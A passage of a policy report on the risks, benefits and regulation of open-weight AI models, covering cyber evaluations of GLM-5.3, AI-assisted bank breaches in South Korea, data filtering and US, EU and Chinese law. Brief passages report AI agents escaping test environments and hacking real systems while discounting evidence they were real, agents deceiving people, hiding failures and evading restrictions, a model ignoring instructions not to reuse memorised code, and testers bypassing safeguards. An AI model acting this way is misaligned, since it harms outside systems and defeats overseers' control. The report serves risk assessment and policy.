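2. How much of this harm already happens without open models?
3. What already protects people against it?
4. How much does the open model add, given those existing risks and defences?
5. How easily can defenders deal with the addition?
6. What is uncertain, and what does the answer assume?

Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. Many showed that a model could help with a harmful task but did not compare it with anything else. The case against open models was stronger for fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators had made these much easier to produce and victims had few good defences.

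How much danger an open model adds depends on which existing tools it is compared with. GPT-6 Astra is better at cyberattacks than any open model, but OpenAI tries to stop customers from using it for them. It therefore belongs in the comparison only to the extent that attackers can get past OpenAI's safeguards. If they usually can, an open model of similar ability adds little danger.

Small increases in risk can also add up to a large one. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time with existing tools, and five new open models each raise the rate by two percentage points. Each developer can truthfully say its own release made little difference, yet together the releases have doubled the success rate. An assessor can detect this cumulative increase by also comparing each model with the tools available a few years earlier.

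### GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had deliberately trained to find vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Claude Fable 5. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Only selected security partners could use it during that time.

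OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within days by warning about open models with near-frontier cyber skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. Both companies compete with Z.ai and gain if customers or governments come to see its model as dangerous. But others have tested GLM-5.3 too. Several of the tests required it to write an exploit, which is code that uses a vulnerability.

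| Tester | What the model had to do | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Write working exploits | 50 successes in 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Write exploits for 41 known flaws in a part of the Chrome browser | 8.34 points out of 16 | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.22; GLM-5.2: 3.37 |
| CAISI | The same kind of test, with the best of three attempts counting | About 9.8 points out of 16 | Z.ai's own result for GLM-5.3: about 8.7 |
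| Irregular, a security research firm | Complete 13 multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 completed at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar test |

*GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) gives figures from Anthropic's test that work out at success rates of 12% and 14%. The difference of six successes could easily be chance. The independent tests support the conclusion that GLM-5.3 is very good at this work. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading American models, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before GLM-5.3's announcement, so Anthropic and CAISI roughly agree.

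Irregular's results are less alarming. An attacker usually needs more than one exploit, because the first computer they break into rarely holds the data they want. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's test attacks, in which it got from one application into protected services, found other routes through the network and coordinated work on several machines. It never completed the other ten. Irregular considers this the best performance it has seen from an open model, but GPT-6 Astra did far better on a similar set.

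### How much the tests can tell

The Japanese test shows how easily an evaluator can miss a model's abilities. GLM-5.3 at first averaged only 0.61 points, well below its predecessor. The institute then found that the model had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so its work on them received no credit. After the institute changed three settings, mostly to do with whether the model had access to its own earlier reasoning, the average rose to 8.34. A developer that stopped after the first run would have published a dangerous model believing it was harmless. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives the full account in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

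These tests may also exaggerate the danger. The Japanese institute tested one part of Chrome by itself, without the protections that confine an attack in the real browser. The vulnerabilities were already known, so GLM-5.3 may have seen explanations of them, or even finished exploits, during training. Irregular found evidence that the model had memorized code in a separate test, which involved finding flaws that researchers had inserted into open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memorized code too.

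Memorised knowledge is still useful to a criminal, since many organisations run software with known vulnerabilities they haven't fixed. It is also cheap to use. The Japanese institute spent an estimated $679 running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks. In eight of them, the model reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can take control of what a program does next, so each success cost about $85.

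GLM-5.3's safeguards did little in any of these tests. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past them between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques, all of which failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but Irregular also reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of its attack tasks, so Anthropic isn't the only source for the finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. GLM-5.3 isn't unusual among Chinese models. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

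GLM-5.3 gives attackers a new ability to write serious exploits cheaply without having to deceive a company that is watching. There is much less evidence about whether they have used it. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It is weak evidence of safety, though, because victims often don't know what software an attacker used, and nobody has records of what people do with a private copy.

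### The South Korean bank breaches

A day later, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), a report from the American security company CrowdStrike, named GLM-5.3 as one of the models used in a series of attacks on South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October.

The breaches exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, according to Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. Shinhan Bank had the largest published total, about 25,000 customers, while KB Kookmin Bank had 119 and Hana Bank had 89. Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, counts only five institutions with confirmed leaks, plus two that detected attempts. The stolen data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. For comparison, a 2025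 breach at the shopping company Coupang affected 33 million people.

The attacker used ARTEX, an open-source Chinese program for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. ARTEX uses a language model to decide what to try. The attacker connected it mainly to DeepSeek v4.1-flash, and also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, a closed American model, through Claude Code (The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026)). Some headlines linked Claude to the attacks because the attacker used Claude Code, but that tool can work with other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) notes that nobody has said which model ran the attacker's remaining Claude Code sessions.

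The models seem mainly to have helped the attacker work faster and reach more targets. Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, said human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. The attacker got in through supporting networks with weaker security, not the banks' core systems, which suggests that AI made it easier to search many institutions for weak points. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said AI now lets people without specialised skills hack with ease. That may be true in general, but investigators haven't published enough to show how skilled this attacker was, or how far the attacks would have got without AI.

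It is even less clear that open weights made a difference. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller, so the attacker doesn't appear to have run it privately. If the reseller was passing requests to DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have detected the attack, and a closed model with equally weak safeguards would have served the attacker just as well. If the reseller was running its own copy, the open weights did matter, because DeepSeek couldn't have cut off access. CrowdStrike's account doesn't show which of these happened. The attacker also used Grok, whose weights were not available.

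The same combination appeared again within weeks. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group that used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets. CrowdStrike uses "Panda" for groups it links to China. A state's hackers would probably have found other tools if DeepSeek had kept its weights private, so open models likely increase the danger from amateurs more than the danger from state hackers.

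### Closed models cause harm too

The Claude Code attacks of 2025 show that criminals and governments can misuse a closed model despite its developer's monitoring. Closed models have also caused harm when no customer was trying to misuse them. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), an article first published in WIRED, mentions agents that escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked outside systems.

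Anthropic's September 2026 review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers four of these cases. Anthropic told Claude models that they were attacking a simulation, but a setup mistake connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The models saw evidence that the systems were real but discounted it.

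Keeping the weights private gives a company control over its customers, but it doesn't protect anyone from the company's own mistakes. The same mistakes could happen in more places with open models, because thousands of organisations can run them without knowing how to contain them. Reuters, in the report carried by AsiaOne, found at least 20 studies in which agents built on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. It found no evidence that these agents had escaped their operators' control, unlike those in the American cases.

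### What a few months give defenders

Because open models trail closed ones, defenders can get a head start. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The open model GLM-5.3 came out about four months later.

Finding a vulnerability protects users only after the software's developer has written a fix and they have installed it. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw on 1 April, the developer publishes a fix on 1 June, and half of all users have installed it by 1 August. At least half the users are safe if an open model that can exploit the flaw comes out on 15 August, but none are if it comes out on 1 June. A lag of a few months between closed and open models can therefore be very valuable to people who install updates promptly, but it does little for a hospital with old equipment that nobody updates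 any more.

The head start is getting shorter, judging by UK AISI's measurements of the cyber lag. Models like GLM-5.3 also make it more dangerous to delay installing fixes. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and in the Japanese test an open model turned some known flaws into working exploits for an average of about $85 each.

Japan's AI Safety Institute suggests that companies consider whether open models can exploit a flaw when they decide which fixes to install first. If tests show that an open model can, a company would check whether it uses the affected product and whether outsiders can reach that product over the internet, then give the fix a higher priority. This is sensible, although the institute hasn't tested whether it leads to better decisions. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that governments can't keep models as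 good as Claude Mythos 5 from criminals for long, so they should prepare for a world in which everyone has one on their own computer.

The lag also helps defenders only if the leading developer uses it. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to the public in April without good safeguards, attackers could have started using it the same day as defenders.

### How open models help defenders

Defenders can use GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, just as attackers can. Z.ai tested it on 269 software projects and reported 2,436 vulnerabilities, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some that were about 40 years old (SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026)). The company also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to check code. How many of the vulnerabilities developers fix matters more than how many the model finds. Many small organisations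 cannot afford a professional security review, and a cheap model gives them an alternative.

When a company checks its code with a closed model, the code and any flaws the model finds pass through another company's servers. If it runs an open model on its own servers, it can keep both private. Safeguards can also hinder defenders, who may need to analyse malicious code when investigating an attack, because filters can't always distinguish this from misuse. After an agent attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the opinion article *When Guardrails Go Wrong* argued that the incident showed how open models make defence easier.

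Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, thinks AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers, according to ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*. But he expects governments to train open models such as GLM and Kimi into powerful cyber weapons. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, concludes that the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on what people decide to build. Defenders have one lasting advantage because they can examine and fix their own source code, though attackers need only one flaw that the defenders missed.

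### Research, privacy and power

Safety researchers can learn things from a model's weights that they can't learn from a closed service. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could also make it hostile in conversations unrelated to code. They discovered this mainly with GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune, but they couldn't look inside it to find out why it happened. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues then reproduced the effect in open models, one with only half a billion parameters. They traced much of it to a single pattern in the models' internal calculations, and suppressing that pattern reduced the hostile behaviour.

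Frontier developers employ many people to do such research on their own models. Open weights let others check the developers' conclusions and ask questions that a company might prefer to avoid. They also let evaluators test a model without its developer's permission. Irregular tested the exact version of GLM-5.3 that Z.ai had published, and anyone else can repeat the test years from now. But understanding a model's internals can also help people remove its safeguards.

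Open weights also protect privacy by removing the monitoring that makes closed models safer. Anthropic caught the 2025 attackers because it can examine how people use Claude, so it can also examine what a journalist asks about a confidential source or what a patient asks about an illness. A company may have strict rules about this, but a court can order it to hand over records, and a hacker can steal them. Someone who runs a model at home has no such records on anyone else's servers. Most users benefit from this privacy, but open weights can't provide it to them without also providing it to the few who are planning a crime.

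The most ambitious argument for openness is that it makes it harder for a few people to concentrate power. If a handful of companies control the best AI, their leaders decide who may use it and for what, and a government could pressure or take over those companies. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI might be able to seize control of a country. Open weights make exclusive access harder to maintain. They also let people keep using a model that their government wants to ban.

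Publishing weights doesn't spread power evenly, because whoever has more chips can run more copies. An aspiring dictator can download the model too. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most powerful abilities among several independent bodies, which is possible without publishing any weights. Open models would prevent exclusive access most effectively if they matched the frontier, but such models would also be the most dangerous in a criminal's hands. A model several months behind the frontier offers less protection and poses less danger.

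### Making open models safer

Because anyone can remove refusals from an open-weight model, some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. This looks most promising for biological weapons, which require specialised knowledge that most users never need. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers, who included staff from EleutherAI and UK AISI, used a list of terms to find documents that might be dangerous, then checked them with a classifier. They trained one model on all the text and others on the filtered text.

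Filtering added less than 1% to the computing required and didn't noticeably harm the models' other abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods. However, a filtered model could still use the dangerous information if someone included it in a prompt or let the model search for it.

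Neil Rathi and Alec Radford refined the approach in 2026 by removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model was about as weak at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, and filtering worked better on larger models. All their models were small, so the result may not apply to a model the size of GLM-5.3.

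Filtering is much less suitable for cybersecurity. A model that understands software well enough to fix a vulnerability also knows a lot about exploiting it, so removing that knowledge would make the model worse at programming, which is what many customers want it for. Z.ai instead trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities.

Another approach is to train a model so that its safeguards survive further training. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that safeguards made this way could withstand hundreds of steps of hostile training. But later that year, Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues examined this and another method and found that small changes to the test could make the protection fail. An attacker can try as many variations as they like on a private copy, so a safeguard that survives only the attacks its inventors thought of offers little protection.

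Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers assumed that the model's safeguards would fail, so they trained versions to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber misuse and tested them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues, reports that even these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" threshold for both dangers. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss added only slightly to what was possible in biology. OpenAI had also filtered some dangerous biological material out of the model's training data.

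This is the most convincing kind of test for an open model, because it measures what an attacker could do after removing the safeguards. It also directly answers the question about marginal risk. But nobody can test a model against methods that don't exist yet. Someone could combine gpt-oss with better tools or training techniques in 2027, and OpenAI couldn't withdraw it. A small developer may also lack the experts and computing power to do the test properly, as the Japanese institute's first attempt with GLM-5.3 suggests.

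A developer can also release a model in stages. In 2019, OpenAI published increasingly large versions of GPT-2 over nine months while it looked for signs of misuse, and it found no strong evidence of any. Z.ai took only two weeks with GLM-5.3. That gave its security partners some time to look for vulnerabilities, but it was too short for most users to install fixes for whatever the partners found. Z.ai also didn't produce working safeguards in that time, judging by Irregular's tests of the published version. Several months would have been far more useful to defenders, but Z.ai's customers would then have received an outdated model, and a competitor might have published something similar first.

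## Who sets the rules for open models?

Developers generally don't need government permission to publish a model's weights in the United States, the European Union or China. The EU requires developers of the largest models to test them before release, and China checks the public services that run on AI models. The US federal government has exempted American open-weight models even from its voluntary tests. Companies therefore make most of the rules, choosing what to release and on what terms. A few websites and software projects determine how easily other people can find and run a model.

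### Who decides on a release

Whoever controls a company decides whether its models are open. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, so he needed no one else's agreement when Meta closed its models in April 2026 and opened some again in August. Liang Wenfeng has similar freedom at DeepSeek, because nearly all of its new investors gave up their votes. Businesses that had built products on either company's models had no say.

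A non-profit has a stated purpose and depends on funders rather than shareholders. Ai2's largest grant pays specifically for open models, so Ai2 couldn't easily use the money to build a closed one. It might still have to release less if a donor's priorities changed.

The members of a consortium have to agree on the rules. Before BigScience released BLOOM, its participants wrote an ethical charter and a new licence. The licence bans a list of harmful uses and requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the same bans, so it doesn't meet the OSI's definition of open source. Reaching agreement took a lot of discussion, but no single member could later decide to keep the model private.

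### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which many developers treat as public infrastructure, is a private company. It sells subscriptions, private storage for businesses and computing power for running models, and hosts most public uploads for free. By 2023 its shareholders included Salesforce, Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm and IBM, according to FW.MEDIA's *HUGGING FACE* (2026). Because so many of its owners are rivals, none could easily use the site to its own advantage.

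In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to one person who spoke to The Information for *Nvidia Agrees to Buy Open Source AI Platform Hugging Face*. AlleyWatch's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face in $12.93B Deal* (2026) reports that 18 million developers and more than 200,000 companies use the site. The price is nearly 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue, which implies revenue of about $150 million. Nvidia is probably paying more for influence over those developers than for their subscriptions. It could, for example, make the versions of models that run best on its chips the easiest to find.

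FW.MEDIA argues that an owner who favoured its own products too much would destroy the neutrality that makes the site valuable. That risk should prevent obvious favouritism, because developers could move to ModelScope or another site. It is less likely to prevent small changes, since few people would leave over the order of search results. The deal also covers the team behind llama.cpp, which joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Many people use that program to run models on chips that Nvidia doesn't make.

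Hugging Face's content rules ban malware, sexual images of children and sexual content about real people without their consent, among other things. Staff act largely on complaints, including those about copyright, and can delete a model or restrict access. In 2022 they disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that an independent researcher had trained on posts from an offensive message board. More than a thousand people had already downloaded it. The company scans files for malicious code, but it doesn't test models for dangerous abilities before hosting them.

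Payment companies can impose stricter rules than the hosts do. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, lost its card processor because of the site's sexual content and banned models designed to imitate real people. The pressure on Civitai mostly moved these models to another host. Users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to the technology news site 404 Media.

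### OpenRouter and Stripe

Stripe, a payments company, agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026. Neither company gave a price. *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) cites reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $8 billion, for a company that investors including Nvidia had valued at about $1.3 billion earlier that year.

When it announced its sale to Stripe, OpenRouter (2026) promised to keep every model "on equal footing" and said no parent company would change that commitment. It expected the sale to close within weeks. Stripe makes no models or chips, so it has less reason than Nvidia to favour particular models or chips. But the promise isn't a contract with developers, and Stripe could decide that some models or hosts carry too much legal risk. Developers could check for favouritism by comparing OpenRouter's choices with the hosts' published prices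 and speeds.

### Shared software

Non-profit foundations hold some of the most important programs for training and running models. Most researchers build and train models with PyTorch, which Meta created. In 2022, Meta transferred it to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation. vLLM, a program for running models that started at the University of California, Berkeley, joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2025.

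The foundation holds the project's name, pays for shared services and organises events. Member companies, including Meta, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Huawei, pay fees and fill seats on its governing board. The board handles money and membership, while each project's maintainers decide which changes to accept. Big companies still have a lot of influence because they employ many of the maintainers.

No member can take the software away from the others, and anyone who dislikes a decision can fork the code, meaning copy it and develop it separately. A fork of vLLM is a working program, but copying every file on Hugging Face would reproduce the models without the millions of users. Nvidia's purchase therefore matters more than a new board member at the PyTorch Foundation would.

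### Can a developer enforce its licence?

Software licences rely on copyright, so a developer that wants to sue for infringement over a broken licence first has to show that it owns a copyright in the weights. American copyright protects only works that have a human author. People write training code, but a program calculates the weights, so a court might decide that nobody owns a copyright in them. The developer could still sue for breach of contract, but a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, and a person who got the file from a friend may never have done so.

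To enforce its terms, a developer also has to notice when someone breaks them. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model, although Meta's terms banned military use. Meta knew about the tool only because the researchers had published a paper. It called the use unauthorised but had no way to stop it.

When a developer found Moonshot's model inside Cursor's Composer 2 in March 2026, people asked whether Cursor's maker, Anysphere, had broken the model's licence, which required very successful products to display the model's name. Moonshot then said that Anysphere had used the model through an authorised partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI. Outsiders couldn't have learned of this partnership from the product, and Moonshot might not have known if a company without such a deal had used its model.

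Licences work much better against large hosting companies than against criminals, on whom a licence's ban on criminal use will have almost no effect. A cloud company that sells Ergo or Kimi K3 has to advertise the fact, and it has lawyers, as well as assets and a reputation to protect, so clauses that require such companies to sign a separate agreement are realistic.

### The United States supports open models but doesn't test them

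In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for leading open models "founded on American values". It left developers to decide whether to release a model, and promised to make it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power. It set no safety conditions for publishing weights.

The US government hasn't given open models the same priority across its policies. In August 2026, the White House published a strategy that names fifteen critical areas of technology. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights in the strategy's 24 pages. The list isn't meant to be complete, and the White House science office still had to produce a separate plan for AI.

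An executive order of June 2026 asked companies to let the government test powerful models before release. The administration finished the details of the testing framework at the start of August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills. Three people familiar with the policy said the same in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Both accounts rely on unnamed sources because the White House kept the framework secret. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. When an advocacy group sued for the records, the government replied that all 60 pages it had found were exempt from disclosure, including a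 seven-page framework dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny).

The tests are voluntary, but executives told Ramkumar that skipping them would be risky if a problem came up later. OpenAI delayed a group of new models until the framework was ready.

The exemption makes some sense because open models are usually months behind closed ones, so the government will already have tested a closed model with similar abilities. But testing before release is more useful for an open model than for a closed one, which its developer can still fix after launch. CAISI can test a published model like GLM-5.3 without permission, but by then its developer can no longer change the copies people have downloaded. A voluntary test lasting a few weeks would be a small burden for companies like Meta or Amazon.

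California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on it by the time of release. If the developer has more than $500 million in revenue, it must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These rules treat open and closed models alike, but the threshold probably excludes nearly every open model. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took only about a tenth of 10²⁶ operations, and Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach that figure.

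### The proposed ban on Chinese models

The administration has repeatedly considered restricting Chinese models. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, describes several ideas:

- The Commerce Department could put more Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would block American access to their technology without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could issue security warnings.
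- An executive order could make American hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models and accept liability if someone compromised them.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who worried about innovation blocked these plans. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and Kimi K3 had renewed the pressure. Axios's sources said the administration preferred to discourage use gradually, through government purchasing rules and public warnings. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported that the administration was still considering a ban in late August. It had not adopted one by November.

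That month officials discussed a milder proposal to make American companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites, according to Reuters in AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It wasn't clear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule. Airbnb responded that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". Reuters' parent company, Thomson Reuters, also uses Qwen, after substantial retraining. The US government itself had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

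The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress from 2025, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models without special approval (MeriTalk). Senator Tom Cotton wants to extend such a ban to contractors, arguing that Chinese developers could hide backdoors that an audit might miss (Semafor). A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular trigger. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes another bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

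The House committees made twelve recommendations in their November report. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems, contract work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure, with narrow exceptions. They also want a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models and other components in a product. To build up American alternatives, the chairmen asked the president to give open-weight developers access to federal computers and to tell agencies to use their models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

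With a bill of materials, Cursor's customers would have known about the Moonshot model. But it works only if everyone in the chain is honest, and a person who uploads a derivative anonymously can leave out its origin. The contractor ban would raise a similar problem, because Congress would have to decide whether a heavily retrained Qwen still counts as Chinese. That decision would matter to Thomson Reuters, which sells information services to federal agencies.

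### The case against a ban

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and about twenty other organisations published an open letter on American leadership in open weights. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports that the letter came amid speculation that the administration would restrict open models. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that closed models can also fail, and that early restrictions would push innovation abroad (Nvidia).

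Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further than the letter by arguing that American companies should stay free to use Chinese models, according to Amanda Liang's *Jensen Huang, Silicon Valley pushback against ban on Chinese open source AI* (2026). David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Axios's sources said that large AI companies or their allies had proposed limits on open models every few months.

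OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all missing from the first list of signatories (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). By 2 August there were 235 signatories, including Amazon and OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). OpenAI's signature weakens the idea that all closed developers want a ban, although OpenAI also publishes small open models. The signatories also have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run Chinese models and many of the others care about savings like Airbnb's.

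The letter makes a good case against banning open weights in general. It is less relevant to a ban on Chinese models alone, since defenders could use Muse Spark Open or Ergo instead. The better arguments against that narrower ban are practical. American open models were weaker than the best Chinese ones in late 2026, so customers would pay more or get less capable models. Attackers would ignore the ban, and officials could easily enforce it against large hosts but not against private copies.

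The security argument for a ban on Chinese models is hard to assess. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects (Bot Mutiny). This could be a side effect of training the models to avoid those subjects, and it doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. But nobody can yet rule out a backdoor by examining a model's weights. A ban is therefore reasonable for military and other sensitive government systems, because the possible damage is large and the government can afford an alternative. The case for stopping Airbnb from summarising support calls with Qwen is much weaker.

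### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. They must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Uploading a model's weights to a public site where Europeans can download them counts as supplying the model in the EU, so the Act also covers Chinese and American developers.

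Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. To qualify for the exemption, they must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model.

The European Commission, which enforces these rules, explained the exemption in guidelines published in July 2025. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use, sets limits based on the number of users or requires some commercial users to get a separate licence. Kimi K3, MiniMax's M3 and Ergo therefore appear to fall outside the exemption, while GLM-5.3-Flash, with its MIT licence, can qualify. A developer can also lose the exemption by charging for the model or making people buy support in order to use it, but it may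 sell optional services alongside free weights.

The exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning its abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that its model is safe despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as risky.

Several open models are close to the line:

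| Model | Estimated operations | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Well below |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ in pretraining | Probably above, with post-training |
| Kimi K3 | Above 10²⁵ if trained on more than 16 trillion tokens | Probably above |

Pretraining V4-Pro took only 3% less computing than the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission also counts post-training and the computing used to generate training data. K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach the threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens (10²⁵ divided by six times its active parameters). DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on twice that many tokens, so K3 probably exceeded the threshold.

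A developer whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but doesn't need approval. It must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Most large Western developers signed a voluntary code that sets out how to meet these duties, but Meta refused in July 2025.

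There is little point in protecting weights from theft when anyone can download them, but open developers have a harder time reducing risk. They can't rely on filters or safeguards that users can remove, so they would have to show that the model is safe enough without them, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model. Models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply. A fine would worry Meta or Alibaba, which do a lot of business in Europe. A withdrawal order could remove the official download but not copies people have already downloaded. A small foreign developer with no European customers might ignore the order.

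### China

China regulates AI mainly through the services people use. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer text, images or other generated content to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public as a service. Uploading weights to Hugging Face therefore doesn't appear to require registration, but launching a chatbot does.

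A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China must assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, registration works like an approval, since officials question the model themselves and can make the company change it. A technical standard for the assessment requires the model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should. The standard lists political risks first, such as undermining state power, and also includes discrimination and breaches of privacy.

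These rules affect foreign users even though they don't cover weights directly. DeepSeek and Alibaba run public services in China, so they train their models to avoid banned political subjects, and much of that training remains in the weights they publish. In 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about those subjects.

China's official policy, including the State Council's "AI Plus" plan, encourages open release. In September 2025, Chinese standards experts published a voluntary safety framework under the regulator's guidance. It warns that criminals can misuse open models and that flaws can spread to models built on them. China has few rules that would stop a developer from publishing a model that is good at cyberattacks, though it strictly regulates what chatbots may tell its citizens.

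### What a developer must do before release

Suppose a company has trained an open-weight model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and it turns out to be very good at hacking.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it test for dangerous abilities? | No | Yes | Not to publish the weights alone |
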